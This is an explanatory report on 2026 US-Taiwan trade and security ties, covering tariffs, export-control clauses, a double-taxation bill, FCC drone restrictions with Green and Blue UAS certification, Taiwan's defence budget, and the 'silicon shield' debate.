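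The security clauses matter more to chipmakers. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, Taiwan would align its export controls with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. The rule extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. Nearly all advanced fabs use American machines, so Washington can already stop TSMC from making certain chips for Chinese customers.

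Taiwan's enforcement would change the most. If a Chinese AI company ordered a restricted processor through a firm in a third country, Taiwanese officials would have clearer grounds to block the shipment themselves. Chipmakers might have to check their customers more thoroughly, but they would be less likely to comply with one government's rules while breaking the other's.

Under the ART, Taiwan would also maintain a comprehensive system for reviewing inbound and outbound investment. Such screening can stop a Chinese buyer from acquiring a sensitive Taiwanese company through an intermediary, or a Taiwanese company from taking advanced production to China. The ART therefore fits BowerGroupAsia's account that the two sides discussed closer coordination on screening better than it fits CNA's report of faster reviews. Taiwan's reviewers could also examine a large Taiwanese investment in Arizona,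 since it is outbound.

Several other provisions limit Taiwan's dealings with China:

- **Research:** Taiwan would make no agreements with China on technologies such as AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.
- **Digital trade:** Under Article 4.3, the United States may end the ART and reimpose tariffs if Taiwan makes a digital trade agreement with China.
- **Infrastructure:** Under Article 5.2.7, Taiwan would phase out technology from "countries of concern" in its digital infrastructure. The clause covers 5G and 6G networks, undersea cables, cloud systems, data centres, and imaging equipment and cranes at ports.
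- **Trade agreements:** Under Article 5.4.6, the United States may end the ART and reimpose tariffs if Taiwan makes a new free trade or preferential economic agreement with China.

Article 5.2.7 covers much more than the 2020 declaration on 5G security and could affect Taiwanese companies that run data centres or ports, even if they make no chips.

The Global Taiwan Institute thinks Article 5.4.6 would not affect Taiwan's main existing trade deal with China, the 2010 Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement, because the article applies to new agreements. The article's effect is less clear for the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade group that both Taiwan and China want to join. If both joined, Washington could treat this as a new preferential agreement between them, which would give it the right, but not the obligation, to leave the ART.

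The ART also ties future tariff exemptions partly to matters that are unrelated to trade and outside chipmakers' control. According to the Global Taiwan Institute, these include Taiwan spending 3 per cent of its GDP on defence, speeding up defence trade and developing shipbuilding.

### How the tariff on other goods changed

The 15 per cent rate in the ART was a discount from a 20 per cent tariff that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Later in February, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency tariffs had no legal basis. The administration then had to replace them with tariffs under other laws, which it was still doing in December.

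| Date in 2026 | Legal basis | Rate on Taiwanese goods covered |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | Emergency powers | 15 per cent agreed, down from 20 |
| From late February | Section 122, a temporary tariff | 10 per cent, as for other countries |
| From 24 July | Section 301, over imports made with forced labour | 10 per cent |
| Proposed on 25 November | Section 301, over excess manufacturing capacity | 15 per cent, with 25 per cent as an alternative |

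Section 122 allows the president to impose a tariff for 150 days without Congress's approval, so the administration needed a replacement by late July. In March it had opened two investigations under Section 301, which allows tariffs against trade practices that the United States judges unfair. One examined whether economies ban imports made with forced labour. The other examined "structural excess capacity", which means an economy's factories can make much more than its own market needs.

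The forced-labour investigation came first. On 23 July, the United States announced duties on imports from 60 economies, including 10 per cent on certain goods from Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). Cheng warned the next day that the rate would still depend on the excess-capacity investigation, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

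On 25 November the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, found that 14 economies had unreasonable practices on excess capacity that burdened American commerce, according to USTR (2026). His office proposed a 15 per cent tariff for Taiwan, the same rate as for Japan, South Korea, the EU and Switzerland and the lowest it proposed. Companies have until 5 January 2027 to comment, and hearings begin on 25 January. The current 10 per cent tariff will continue until USTR finishes the process, Taiwan's cabinet said in 東森美洲電視's *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」* (2026).

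Taiwanese officials emphasise that the proposed rate is "non-stacking", meaning it would include the normal duty and replace the July duty. The total duty on a machine with a normal duty of 4 per cent would be 15 per cent, rather than the 29 per cent due if all three charges applied separately. Kung said companies were relieved because they had feared the two Section 301 duties would add up to more than 15 per cent (黃, 2026, *台灣關稅恐從10%升至15%、對日韓優勢將消失？*).

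The proposal would still raise Taiwan's rate from 10 per cent, and Taiwan would lose its advantage over Japan and South Korea. Japanese and South Korean goods face a 12.5 per cent tariff under the July measure (郭, 2026, *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加*), but all three would have the same rate under the new proposal.

Chipmakers are less exposed to the Section 301 tariffs than other manufacturers. USTR's notice excludes goods subject to Section 232, including semiconductors, as 안 (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. Computers and servers are also exempt, according to 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. But some power and cooling equipment is exempt only if it is for civil aircraft, so companies that ship such parts separately for data centres could have to pay the tariffs.

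In the first nine months of 2026, Taiwan exported $180.5 billion of electronics and information products to the United States, 72.5 per cent more than a year earlier. Other industrial exports grew by 5.7 per cent to $26.4 billion. A machine-tool maker may therefore worry much more about the Section 301 rate than TSMC does.

The alternative rate of 25 per cent is a larger risk. USTR may consider this rate if it is dissatisfied with a government's commitments, and Taiwan's cabinet described it as a tariff on all of an economy's products. If USTR applied it that broadly, chips and servers might lose their exemptions. The cabinet said it was confident that both sides would keep to 15 per cent.

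### Has Taiwan's parliament approved the ART?

As of 26 November 2026, the government had not submitted the ART to Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, for approval. Cheng said it would do so, together with the text of the investment memorandum, once the United States had finished the excess-capacity investigation and Taiwan had confirmed its 15 per cent rate, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Hearings are due to begin on 25 January, so parliament is unlikely to receive them before 2027.

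The Supreme Court ruling is the main reason for the delay. Taiwan had agreed to open its market in return for a lower American tariff, and the court removed the tariff's legal basis. In March an economics ministry official said Taiwan was still asking Washington about the new legal basis before sending the agreement to parliament, Newtalk reported. If legislators had approved it then, they would have accepted Taiwan's obligations without knowing the tariff rate its exporters would face.

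A delay does not guarantee that the ART will be approved. The opposition Kuomintang has criticised it as a threat to food safety and to Taiwanese carmakers and farmers. Taiwan would, for example, cut its tariff on American passenger cars from 17.5 per cent to zero. Kung said the lower rates can apply only after the ART takes effect and parliament then amends Taiwan's tariff law.

Taiwanese scholars warned in June that the United States might respond with higher tariffs if Taiwan's legislature rejects the agreement, since Section 301 sets no maximum rate (廖, 2026, *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警：301稅率無上限*). The opposition could still demand better terms, but the threat of higher tariffs makes it harder to reject the agreement altogether.

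The investment memorandum has already had some effect. The Supreme Court ruling did not affect Section 232, and Taiwan's cabinet said the United States has applied the promised rates since May to Taiwanese car parts, wood products and certain metals in aircraft parts. The chip quota could in principle begin in the same way, before the ART takes effect. Taiwan's promises on export controls and China depend more directly on what the Legislative Yuan decides.

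### How one dividend is taxed twice

Neither deal resolves double taxation, which officials also discussed at the sixth EPPD round. A tax treaty normally sets out which government may tax a company's income and how much the other must reduce its own tax. The United States has treaties or similar arrangements with more than 60 jurisdictions, and Taiwan is its largest trading partner without one, according to a letter from business groups published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

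Suppose an American subsidiary pays US corporate tax on its profits, then pays its Taiwanese parent a $100 million dividend. The United States withholds 30 per cent of the dividend, its standard rate for owners in countries without a US tax treaty. Taiwan counts the whole dividend as the parent's income and applies its 20 per cent corporate tax. If neither government gave relief, the parent would keep $50 million.

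Taiwanese law already reduces double taxation by letting companies subtract foreign tax from their Taiwanese tax on the same income. The $30 million that the parent paid in the United States cancels the $20 million in tax it owes in Taiwan, but Taiwan does not refund the remaining $10 million. A bill in Congress, the *United States-Taiwan Expedited Double Tax Relief Act*, would lower the American withholding rate to 10 per cent for a parent with a large enough stake.

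| Treatment of the $100 million dividend | US withholding | Taiwanese tax | Parent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Taiwanese tax credit only | $30 million | $0 | $70 million |
| Taiwanese credit and the US bill | $10 million | $10 million | $80 million |

The company would gain $10 million from the bill, and Taiwan's government would collect another $10 million that now goes to the United States. American companies in Taiwan would also benefit, because the bill takes effect only if Taiwan gives them comparable relief.

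A large chipmaker can postpone the tax on dividends by reinvesting its American profits in more plants. Smaller suppliers may need the money at home sooner. If they send engineers to install equipment in Arizona, they may also owe American tax on part of their profits, even without a permanent office there. The bill would set clearer limits on when such work becomes taxable. Taiwan's representative in Washington, Yui Tah-ray, said in July that relief was especially important for small and medium-sized companies, CNA reported.

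### The relief bill in Congress

The United States cannot easily sign an ordinary tax treaty with a government it does not recognise. Members of Congress therefore drafted the relief as a change to American tax law. The House passed an earlier version in January 2024 as part of a larger tax package, which stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill, H.R. 33, by 423 votes to 1 in January 2025.

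The bill then stalled in the Senate Finance Committee, although the Congressional Budget Office found that it would not increase the federal deficit. Taiwan's foreign ministry said in July 2026 that one senator opposed all tax bills, and that a small measure like this might have to wait for a larger bill in the next Congress. The pro-Beijing Hong Kong China News Agency reported this in an article critical of Taiwan's investment policy, but the Senate's inaction is consistent with this explanation.

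On 17 November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan and other business groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking them to pass the bill before the end of the year.

If the Senate does not pass H.R. 33 before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and the House will have to vote again. An expert quoted by CNA in June expected progress on double taxation in 2027.

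## How can Taiwanese drone makers enter the American market?

To sell a new drone in the United States, a Taiwanese company needs an exemption from a ban on foreign-made models. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, imposed the ban in December 2025, five weeks before the sixth EPPD round. The most useful exemption covers products on Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of vetted drones and components. Green UAS, an American industry association's commercial scheme, can help a company get its products onto that list. In June 2026 the Taiwanese research institute ITRI became the first organisation outside the United States authorised to carry out Green UAS evaluations.

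Taiwan's drone exports grew quickly in 2026, but the largest buyers were in Europe. At home, the Legislative Yuan left domestic drones out of a special defence budget in May.

### Why the dialogue covered components

The U.S. Senate's *Blue Skies for Taiwan Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to help Taiwanese suppliers, states that the vast majority of drones on the commercial market contain Chinese parts. A company can assemble a drone in Taiwan or Texas and still depend on China for its motors, battery, camera or radio. This is why, in January, the two sides discussed certifying components.

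The flight controller is one of the most sensitive parts. It is a small computer that reads the drone's motion sensors many times a second and adjusts each motor's speed to keep the aircraft level and on course. Someone who could alter its software could crash the drone or ground a whole fleet. A radio or camera could also send images and locations to an outsider. US security agencies justified the FCC ban by warning that an outsider could use foreign drones to collect sensitive data or disable them through software updates.

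The main concern with Chinese motors is supply, since a plain electric motor collects no data. China could stop selling them during a crisis, when the United States and Taiwan would need large numbers of drones.

A 2019 US law already bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios or cameras, so one such part can disqualify a drone that is otherwise American or Taiwanese. If drone makers can choose from a list of vetted components, they have to trace the origins of fewer parts themselves, and a small Taiwanese supplier can sell to several drone makers after one review.

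### The Covered List

Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before they can be imported or sold in the United States, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The FCC cannot authorise equipment on its Covered List, which contains products that security agencies judge to be an unacceptable risk.

The list used to name particular companies, such as Huawei. Congress had told the FCC to add equipment from the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel by 22 December 2025 unless security agencies cleared it, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones* (2026). But a group of agencies convened by the White House recommended adding all foreign-made drones and their critical components, and the FCC did so on 22 December.

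The new entry depends on where a company makes a product, so a Taiwanese drone gets the same treatment as a Chinese one. The agencies' reasoning, given in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), was that drones and critical components "must be produced in the United States". The ban favours American suppliers, whereas Taipei hopes Taiwanese suppliers will replace Chinese ones in the "non-red" supply chain that Taiwan's economics ministry described after the dialogue.

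The ban applies to new models. Companies may keep importing and selling drones that the FCC authorised earlier, but they need a new authorisation for any new version. This gives some protection to older Taiwanese models, but also to older Chinese ones.

The rules for components are less clear. The agencies listed flight controllers, radios, navigation systems, ground control stations, batteries and motors as critical. But the test laboratory CKCCS (2026) interprets the ban as covering only devices that need FCC authorisation because they emit radio signals, intentionally or not. The trade site DRONELIFE reports that the FCC takes a similar view of generic batteries, which do not normally need authorisation. Under this interpretation, a Taiwanese company could still sell a plain motor to an American drone maker, but would need an exemption to sell a flight controller with a built-in radio.

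There were four exemptions in the version of the list that the FCC (2026) published on 21 July:

- **Blue UAS:** Drones and components on the Pentagon's list are exempt until 1 January 2028.
- **Buy American:** Products made in the United States are exempt until the same date if American components account for more than 65 per cent of the total component cost.
- **Conditional Approval:** The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can clear a particular foreign product.
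- **Toys:** Foreign-made toy drones have been exempt since June.

The FCC introduced the exemptions for Blue UAS and Buy American on 7 January 2026, less than three weeks before the dialogue. They were due to last a year, but the FCC extended them in July at the Pentagon's request.

A Taiwanese company could use the Buy American exemption by opening an American assembly plant. If the components of its drone cost $1,000, more than $650 worth would have to be American, which leaves less than $350 for parts from Taiwan. The exemption may therefore be more useful to a component maker that supplies an American brand than to a company that wants to export its own drones.

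Applicants for Conditional Approval have to disclose their ownership and the origin of every component, and submit a plan to move production to the United States. The approval has no fixed end date, but a company that doesn't follow its plan loses it.

According to the FCC (2026), the Pentagon had granted Conditional Approvals for drone products from 17 companies by 24 July. None of the companies appears to be Taiwanese. But the Pentagon had approved internet routers, which face a similar ban, from several Taiwanese companies, including Gemtek, Sercomm and Askey, so Taiwanese origin does not seem to be an obstacle in itself.

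The rules may become stricter. In July the FCC (2026) asked for comments on stopping sales of foreign drones with possible military uses, including those with thermal cameras, those that fly in swarms and those weighing 55 pounds or more. This would apply even to models it had already authorised, unless they were exempt. The same day it began proceedings against Odyssey Robot for falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. The FCC later took steps against equipment containing prohibited components, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

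### How Green UAS tests a flight controller

A Taiwanese company that has designed a flight controller with a built-in radio would start by listing every chip, circuit board and piece of software in the product and collecting evidence of where each came from. If the radio chip turned out to be Chinese, the company's engineers would have to replace it, adapt the software to the new chip and test the controller again. For a small supplier, this could take longer than the formal evaluation.

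The company could then apply for Green UAS, which the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI) runs. AUVSI developed the scheme with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that helps the military buy commercial technology. Assessors look at three main areas, according to sUAS News' *AUVSI launch green UAS scheme for America* (2023):

- **The company:** whether it protects its own computers and accounts, since an intruder could use them to tamper with the product.
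- **The product:** whether the device and its software resist attack.
- **The supply chain:** where the parts come from and what risks their suppliers pose.

For drones that are not going on to Blue UAS, they also examine remote operation and network connections.

The product tests include penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into the device with the maker's permission. For the flight controller, they might try to load altered software, take over the radio link or extract stored flight data. The company would fix any serious weaknesses and resubmit the product.

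AUVSI has since divided the scheme into two levels. Green UAS Cleared is a faster review for companies that need to meet procurement deadlines, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Enhances Green UAS Program With New Tiers*. Green UAS Certified covers more areas, the drone reseller MFE said.

A motor without electronics would need little or no penetration testing, so the review would mostly concern its origin. Origin can be hard to establish because many motors use rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. A motor wound and assembled in Taiwan may therefore still depend on Chinese material.

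### What Blue UAS adds

Green UAS gives customers evidence that a product is secure. Police forces, power companies and other buyers may ask for it, but it does not by itself let anyone sell a new foreign drone in the United States. The FCC's list of exemptions includes Blue UAS but not Green UAS, although DRONELIFE (2026) reported that AUVSI's chief executive, Michael Robbins, called Green UAS "today an exemption from the FCC Covered List".

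Robbins also called Green UAS "a pathway to Blue UAS", which is probably the better description. A company can use a Green certificate to seek a place on the Blue list, and if it's listed, it would qualify for the FCC's exemption.

The Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency took over the Blue list from DIU in late 2025. The list has two parts, one for complete drones and one, called the Framework, for components and software. The FCC's exemption covers both, so the Taiwanese company could seek approval for its flight controller without building a whole drone.

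Companies have found it hard to reach the Blue list without a military customer. According to an older DIU page, a Pentagon organisation could request and pay for a new drone's review. AUVSI's scheme lets a company start without such a sponsor. AUVSI said in 2025 that the Green certification process fully met the Blue requirements of the time, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *AUVSI Announced as a Blue UAS Recognized Assessor*. AUVSI and DIU had already agreed on a way for companies to share Green test data on components with the Pentagon, according to the same journal's *AUVSI and DIU Announce MOU to Improve Drone Cybersecurity* (2024).

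Meeting the requirements does not guarantee a listing, because the Pentagon makes the final decision. The table compares what each status would let the Taiwanese company do with a new flight controller that needs FCC authorisation.

| Status | Who decides | Can the FCC authorise it? | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate or exemption | Nobody | No | Buyers outside the United States |
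| Green UAS only | AUVSI | No | Buyers outside the United States that value the certificate |
| Blue UAS | Defense Contract Management Agency | Yes, until 1 January 2028 | Makers of drones for the US military, other agencies and companies |
| Conditional Approval | Pentagon or Department of Homeland Security | Yes, while the company follows its plan to move production | Makers of drones for American companies and consumers |

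Complete drones on the Blue list can also appear in the General Services Administration's purchasing catalogues, which federal agencies use to order goods on agreed terms. Being listed there makes a sale easier, but an agency still has to choose the drone and have money for it.

The exemption's 2028 end date is awkward for a company that is only now starting. Green UAS certification might take six months to a year, and the company would then need more time for the Blue list and the FCC. If it obtained FCC authorisation before the exemption ended, it could probably keep selling that model under the usual rule for older authorisations, but it would be less certain of being able to sell its next model.

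### ITRI becomes an evaluator

Taiwanese companies once had to rely on US assessors for Green UAS. ITRI began to change this in January 2026, when it signed an agreement with AUVSI in Washington on penetration testing and technical evaluation, according to *助攻無人機產業接軌國際市場 工研院攜手AUVSI推動Green UAS認可評鑑* (羅, 2026). Taiwan NGO (2026) reported that the Taiwanese foreign ministry's drone diplomacy task force signed a separate letter of intent with AUVSI in Detroit on 12 May, covering training and certification.

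On 4 June, ITRI announced that it had been authorised as a Green UAS evaluator (Focus Taiwan, *ITRI becomes Green UAS evaluation body under U.S. drone program*, 2026). Robbins and AIT's Raymond Greene attended the ceremony, which suggests that the US government supported the arrangement even though Green UAS is a private scheme. Taiwanese companies can now work with engineers who speak their language and send prototypes to an evaluator in Taiwan instead of shipping them to the United States.

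Washinmura's *AIDC First to Apply for Green UAS Certification* (2026) reports that Chang Chen-yuan, who heads ITRI's mechanical systems laboratories, expected an evaluation to take about six months instead of a year because ITRI can check several areas at once. Chang also said many companies had already registered.

The state-backed Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation (AIDC) was the first to apply. It also signed a memorandum with ITRI to cooperate on Green UAS testing, so AUVSI will need to make sure that AIDC does not influence the evaluation of its own products or its competitors'.

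By early December 2026, no one had published a total for the Taiwanese products that had passed. The number was probably small, because each evaluation took six months and a company that applied in June would have finished around December at the earliest. Liao (2026), in *Taiwan drones advance to Green UAS certification, accelerate US market push*, had also expected ITRI's work to speed up certification only in the second half of the year.

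At least one Taiwanese company, Thunder Tiger, reached the Blue list before ITRI became an evaluator. Its Overkill attack drone was on the list by September 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan emerging as hub for next-generation unmanned systems* (2025). ITRI's new role may matter more to smaller companies that cannot easily manage an American review from Taiwan.

Some Taiwanese drone makers need help with the paperwork. On 13 August, twelve Taiwanese companies completed training for the Blue list with Edgesource, an American assessor, according to Li (2026), in *Taiwan Drones Weekly News Roundup*. They learned how to register with the Pentagon, document the origin of parts and show that they protect software updates. Shares in one of them, the metal-stamping company Jiin Ming, rose by as much as 7.58 per cent on the news. The company did not yet have an approved product, so investors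 were betting on later sales.

### The joint programme and the Blue Skies bill

Congress has tried to bring Taiwanese suppliers into American military programmes. Its defence authorisation bill for 2026 gave the Pentagon until 1 March to start a joint drone programme with Taiwan, according to Tsai and Hiciano's TaiwanPlus report *US-Taiwan Drone Collaboration Poised To Expand From Next Year* (December 2025). The two sides would develop and produce drones together so that their armed forces could use compatible systems.

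Su Tzu-yun, an analyst at a Taiwanese defence ministry think tank, told TaiwanPlus that American companies were better at design and Taiwanese ones at mass production. Su thought the programme could produce results within six months to a year.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the March deadline. American and Taiwanese organisations worked together on drones during the year. Li counted four "firsts" in joint production in August alone, including a preliminary agreement on the Mighty Hornet I, a Taiwanese loitering munition (a drone that circles before diving at its target). But companies and research institutes can make such agreements without a formal programme, so they are weak evidence that one exists.

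In June, Congress was still considering money for joint development. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 included up to $1 billion in security aid for Taiwan, according to *Defense Bills Advance with Key Taiwan Provisions* (2026) by FAPA, a pro-Taiwan advocacy group in Washington. Taiwan and the United States could use part of the aid to develop uncrewed systems together.

The Blue Skies for Taiwan Act deals more directly with certification. Senators Jeff Merkley, Ted Cruz and John Curtis introduced it on 26 March 2026. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of state would have to set up a working group of officials, companies and academics. The group would assess how many drones Taiwan can produce and find out what keeps Taiwanese parts off the Blue list. It would also identify components that Pentagon programmes could adopt within 12 to 24 months,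 and report to Congress every year.

The bill would also create a fast track for Taiwanese companies. Officials would speed up export-control reviews and simplify technical reviews for components with no China-linked parts. The United States could accept Taiwanese cybersecurity standards or test results where appropriate, so companies would not have to pay for the same test twice. The maker of the flight controller would gain most if the Pentagon accepted ITRI's results directly.

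The State Department would lead this work. It also leads the EPPD, which could help connect the two. But the Pentagon keeps the Blue list, so diplomats can't add a drone to it themselves. The senators instructed the working group to build on existing work, so it could draw on the drone talks from January.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved an amended version of the bill. The committee removed a section authorising Congress to provide whatever money the work needed, and added language to protect existing US policy on China and Taiwan. Without a separate budget, agencies would have to find the staff for the fast track themselves. Like the double-taxation bill, the Blue Skies bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027.

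### The Drone Dominance Program

The Pentagon's $1 billion Drone Dominance Program could create demand for Taiwanese products. The Pentagon is using it to buy large numbers of cheap drones in phases. Inside Unmanned Systems described the program as a push to buy American-made drones, while FAPA saw an opening for production in allied countries.

Thunder Tiger's progress somewhat supports FAPA's view. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, where Liao works, reported in May that the company had advanced to the second phase. This does not mean that other Taiwanese companies will have the same chance, or that Thunder Tiger will win large orders.

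A Taiwanese company can also enter the market by supplying an American brand. More than 20 Taiwanese companies already supply the American drone makers Skydio and Anduril, according to figures from Jiin Ming that Li reported. These suppliers may earn less per drone than Thunder Tiger, but they do not have to win a Pentagon competition themselves.

### Taiwan's drone industry

According to Jiin Ming's figures, the output of Taiwan's drone industry grew from NT$5 billion in 2024 to NT$12.9 billion, or about $410 million, in 2025. The value of complete drones sold abroad rose more than twentyfold. By August 2026, Taiwan had exported more than 200,000 drones that year, more than in all of 2025, according to Cathy Fang, an analyst at DSET, a government-backed think tank in Taipei.

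The drone industry is still very small by Taiwanese standards. Taiwan's electronics companies sold more to the United States on an average day in the first nine months of 2026 than its drone makers produced in all of 2025. Taiwan NGO noted that most drone companies are small or medium-sized and that few foreign buyers know their brands.

The Czech Republic and Poland were the top destinations for Taiwanese drones exported in 2026, and many of those drones may have gone on to Ukraine. The export boom is therefore not evidence that Taiwanese companies have entered the American market, though a company that has made thousands of drones for Europe will have practice producing them cheaply and fixing faults.

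Besides American rules, Taiwanese drone makers face long certification times in several markets, which are pushing them towards joint ventures and local production, according to *Foreign drone certification rules push Taiwan firms toward JVs* (Liao, 2026). A local partner can deal with regulators and customers, but some of the profits and jobs then leave Taiwan.

Some suppliers also want a larger role in designing the drones. Asad Badruddin of AUVSI's California chapter said at a Taipei forum that a supplier can become a partner if it asks what its motors are for and helps solve the customer's problems, while one that only quotes a price for 10,000 motors is easy to replace. Badruddin cited GTOC, a Taiwanese company that makes products for the American drone maker Firestorm and is helping it enter the Taiwanese market, Li reported.

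Fang summed up the technical gaps as "three chips, two software". Taiwan needs better control, positioning and communication chips, as well as software for commanding drones and flying them autonomously. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but drones need specialised ones in fairly small numbers, and chip designers have had more reason to work on phones and AI servers.

Companies rarely publish their parts lists, so it is hard to tell how many Taiwanese drones still contain Chinese parts. Even approved companies face questions about Chinese parts. DIGITIMES reported in May that Thunder Tiger had rejected claims about Chinese links in its supply chain. A new review could settle such a dispute if assessors can trace the disputed parts to their original makers.

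### Costs and tariffs

Taiwanese drone makers struggle to compete with Chinese companies, which have more customers and suppliers and can spread their costs over far more drones. Suppose a company that makes flight controllers spends $200,000 on replacing Chinese parts and getting certified. It has to recover $100 on each controller if it sells 2,000, but only $1 on each if it sells 200,000.

The FCC's ban reduces this disadvantage in the United States because Chinese companies cannot bring in new models. Taiwanese companies with an exemption would compete mainly with American drone makers and other exempt foreign companies. They would still have to compete with Chinese prices in countries without a similar ban.

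Taiwanese drone makers may also get a lower US tariff than other foreign suppliers. In late November 2026, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said Taiwan had secured a 15 per cent rate for drones in a Section 232 investigation, with no other duties added (謝, 2026). Cheng called it the lowest rate in the world.

At that rate, an American importer would pay $150 in duty on a $1,000 Taiwanese drone. The rate is a relief only compared with higher tariffs, and it does not help a company that lacks FCC authorisation. A company that made its drones in the United States would avoid the duty on finished drones, but it might still pay tariffs on imported parts.

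### The special defence budget

Orders from Taiwan's armed forces could help drone makers lower their costs and show foreign customers that their products work. In late 2025, Taiwan's defence ministry announced plans to buy 50,000 drones over two years, including small attack drones and coastal surveillance aircraft, TaiwanPlus reported. President Lai's government then asked the Legislative Yuan to authorise NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) in special defence spending, part of it for domestic drones.

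On 8 May 2026 the opposition majority authorised NT$780 billion, about 62 per cent of that amount, in a vote along party lines. O'Connor, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Weekly Arms Update* that the money is only for American weapons. About NT$300 billion will pay for sales that Washington announced in December, including rocket launchers, artillery and anti-tank missiles, and the remaining NT$480 billion is for sales not yet announced. Legislators cut the proposed spending on domestic drones.

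The government objected to the smaller budget. Defence officials warned that a lack of money could delay programmes including the Strong Bow missile defence system and equipment that lets troops share battlefield information. The opposition Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party said they had acted responsibly and fought "corruption and waste".

The opposition may have kept the American weapons because Taiwan buys most of them through the US government, while domestic drone contracts would have gone to local companies it might suspect of having ties to Lai's party. Concern about waste is a reason to inspect such contracts closely, but it is a weaker argument for giving domestic drones no money.

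Greene did not criticise the decision directly. At a forum in Taipei a month later, he said continued investment in deterrence and resilience was vital, especially in uncrewed systems (Fang and Khan, 2026, *US envoy lauds Taiwan's investments*).

Liao (2026) reports in *Taiwan drone makers pivot to non-China supply chains to win overseas markets* that, according to executives, unstable defence budgets at home had made international sales their main source of growth. This makes American certification more valuable to drone makers, but also harder to afford, since they have fewer orders at home to pay for it.

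In August the cabinet proposed a record regular defence budget for 2027, which could be another source of money for drones. The parties were also negotiating a separate law on buying them. According to Li, by late August they had not agreed on who would run the purchases, how much the government could spend or when the purchases would begin.

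## Does this cooperation make Taiwan more secure?

Cooperation with the United States on chips, networks and drones could help Taiwan keep functioning in a crisis. It is less clear that this cooperation makes China less likely to attack or the United States more likely to defend the island. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. In 2026 President Trump kept the longstanding American wording on Taiwan's status, but held back $14 billion of weapons for Taiwan and described them as leverage with Beijing.

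### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan and the United States believe that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island. The argument for this "silicon shield" has four steps:

1. The United States, China and most other large economies need chips that only Taiwan can make in large numbers.
2. A war or blockade would stop production. Taiwan's fabs depend on imported machines, chemicals and fuel, so an invader could not simply capture them and keep them running.
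3. China would therefore damage its own economy by attacking, and the United States would suffer badly if it let an attack happen.
4. This makes China less likely to attack and the United States more likely to arm or defend Taiwan.

There is good evidence that a war over Taiwan would do serious economic damage. According to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), Bloomberg Economics found in February 2026 that a war could severely reduce the supply of chips for cars, planes, smartphones and AI data centres. But dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island only if it would deter China from attacking or lead the United States to defend Taiwan, and this is much harder to show.

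China's leaders may be willing to accept the losses from a war over Taiwan. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) reports that Xi has made control of Taiwan a key goal since coming to power in 2012 and has vowed to achieve it by force if necessary. US export controls keep many of the most advanced chips out of China, so Chinese AI companies would lose less than American ones if Taiwan's fabs stopped. The ART would tighten those controls, which may help the United States in the AI race but would also give China less to lose.

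The United States has more to lose, but it could respond in several ways. If China blockaded Taiwan and chip shipments stopped, an American president who urgently needed the chips might send the navy to escort cargo ships, or might press Taipei to accept some of Beijing's terms so that shipments resumed. If bombing had already destroyed the fabs, defending Taiwan would not bring the chips back for years. Dependence on Taiwan's chips therefore gives the United States a stronger reason to prevent a war than to fight one.

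History does not show whether Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese invasion. China has not invaded Taiwan, but it also did not invade in the decades before the island made advanced chips. American military power and the difficulty of landing an army across the strait could be enough to explain this.

### Would American plants make Taiwan dispensable?

Many Taiwanese worry that the United States will care less about the island once it can make advanced chips at home. The Stimson Center wrote in May 2026 that the Trump administration's forceful push to move production had reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States and raised doubts about whether Taiwan's chip industry helps protect the island. It gave no polling figures, so the size of the change is unclear.

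Trump added to the worry a week later when he told Fox News, "I'd like to see everybody making chips over in Taiwan come into America" (quoted in Mistreanu, *Trump thinks Taiwan is a ‘very good negotiating chip’ with China*, 2026). He also repeated an old accusation that Taiwan had stolen the industry from the United States. According to a transcript in Central News Agency's *Trump Discusses Taiwan Issue in Fox News Interview* (2026), he recommended the move partly because the situation around Taiwan was so tense. Trump thus treated the danger to the fabs as a reason to move them, whereas the silicon shield argument treats it as a reason to protect the island.

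The Stimson Center nevertheless argues that cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield. American and Taiwanese companies are investing heavily together, and they need the chips now, long before the Arizona plants can supply most of them. Even if American plants met the administration's target of 40 per cent of US demand, the other 60 per cent would have to come from abroad, mostly from Taiwan.

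This argument is good for the next few years but weaker for the 2030s, when more of the American plants should be running. If TSMC still developed its newest processes and packaged most of its chips in Taiwan by then, the Arizona plants would depend on the island too. If it could run the American plants independently of the island, the United States could protect its investment in TSMC without protecting Taiwan.

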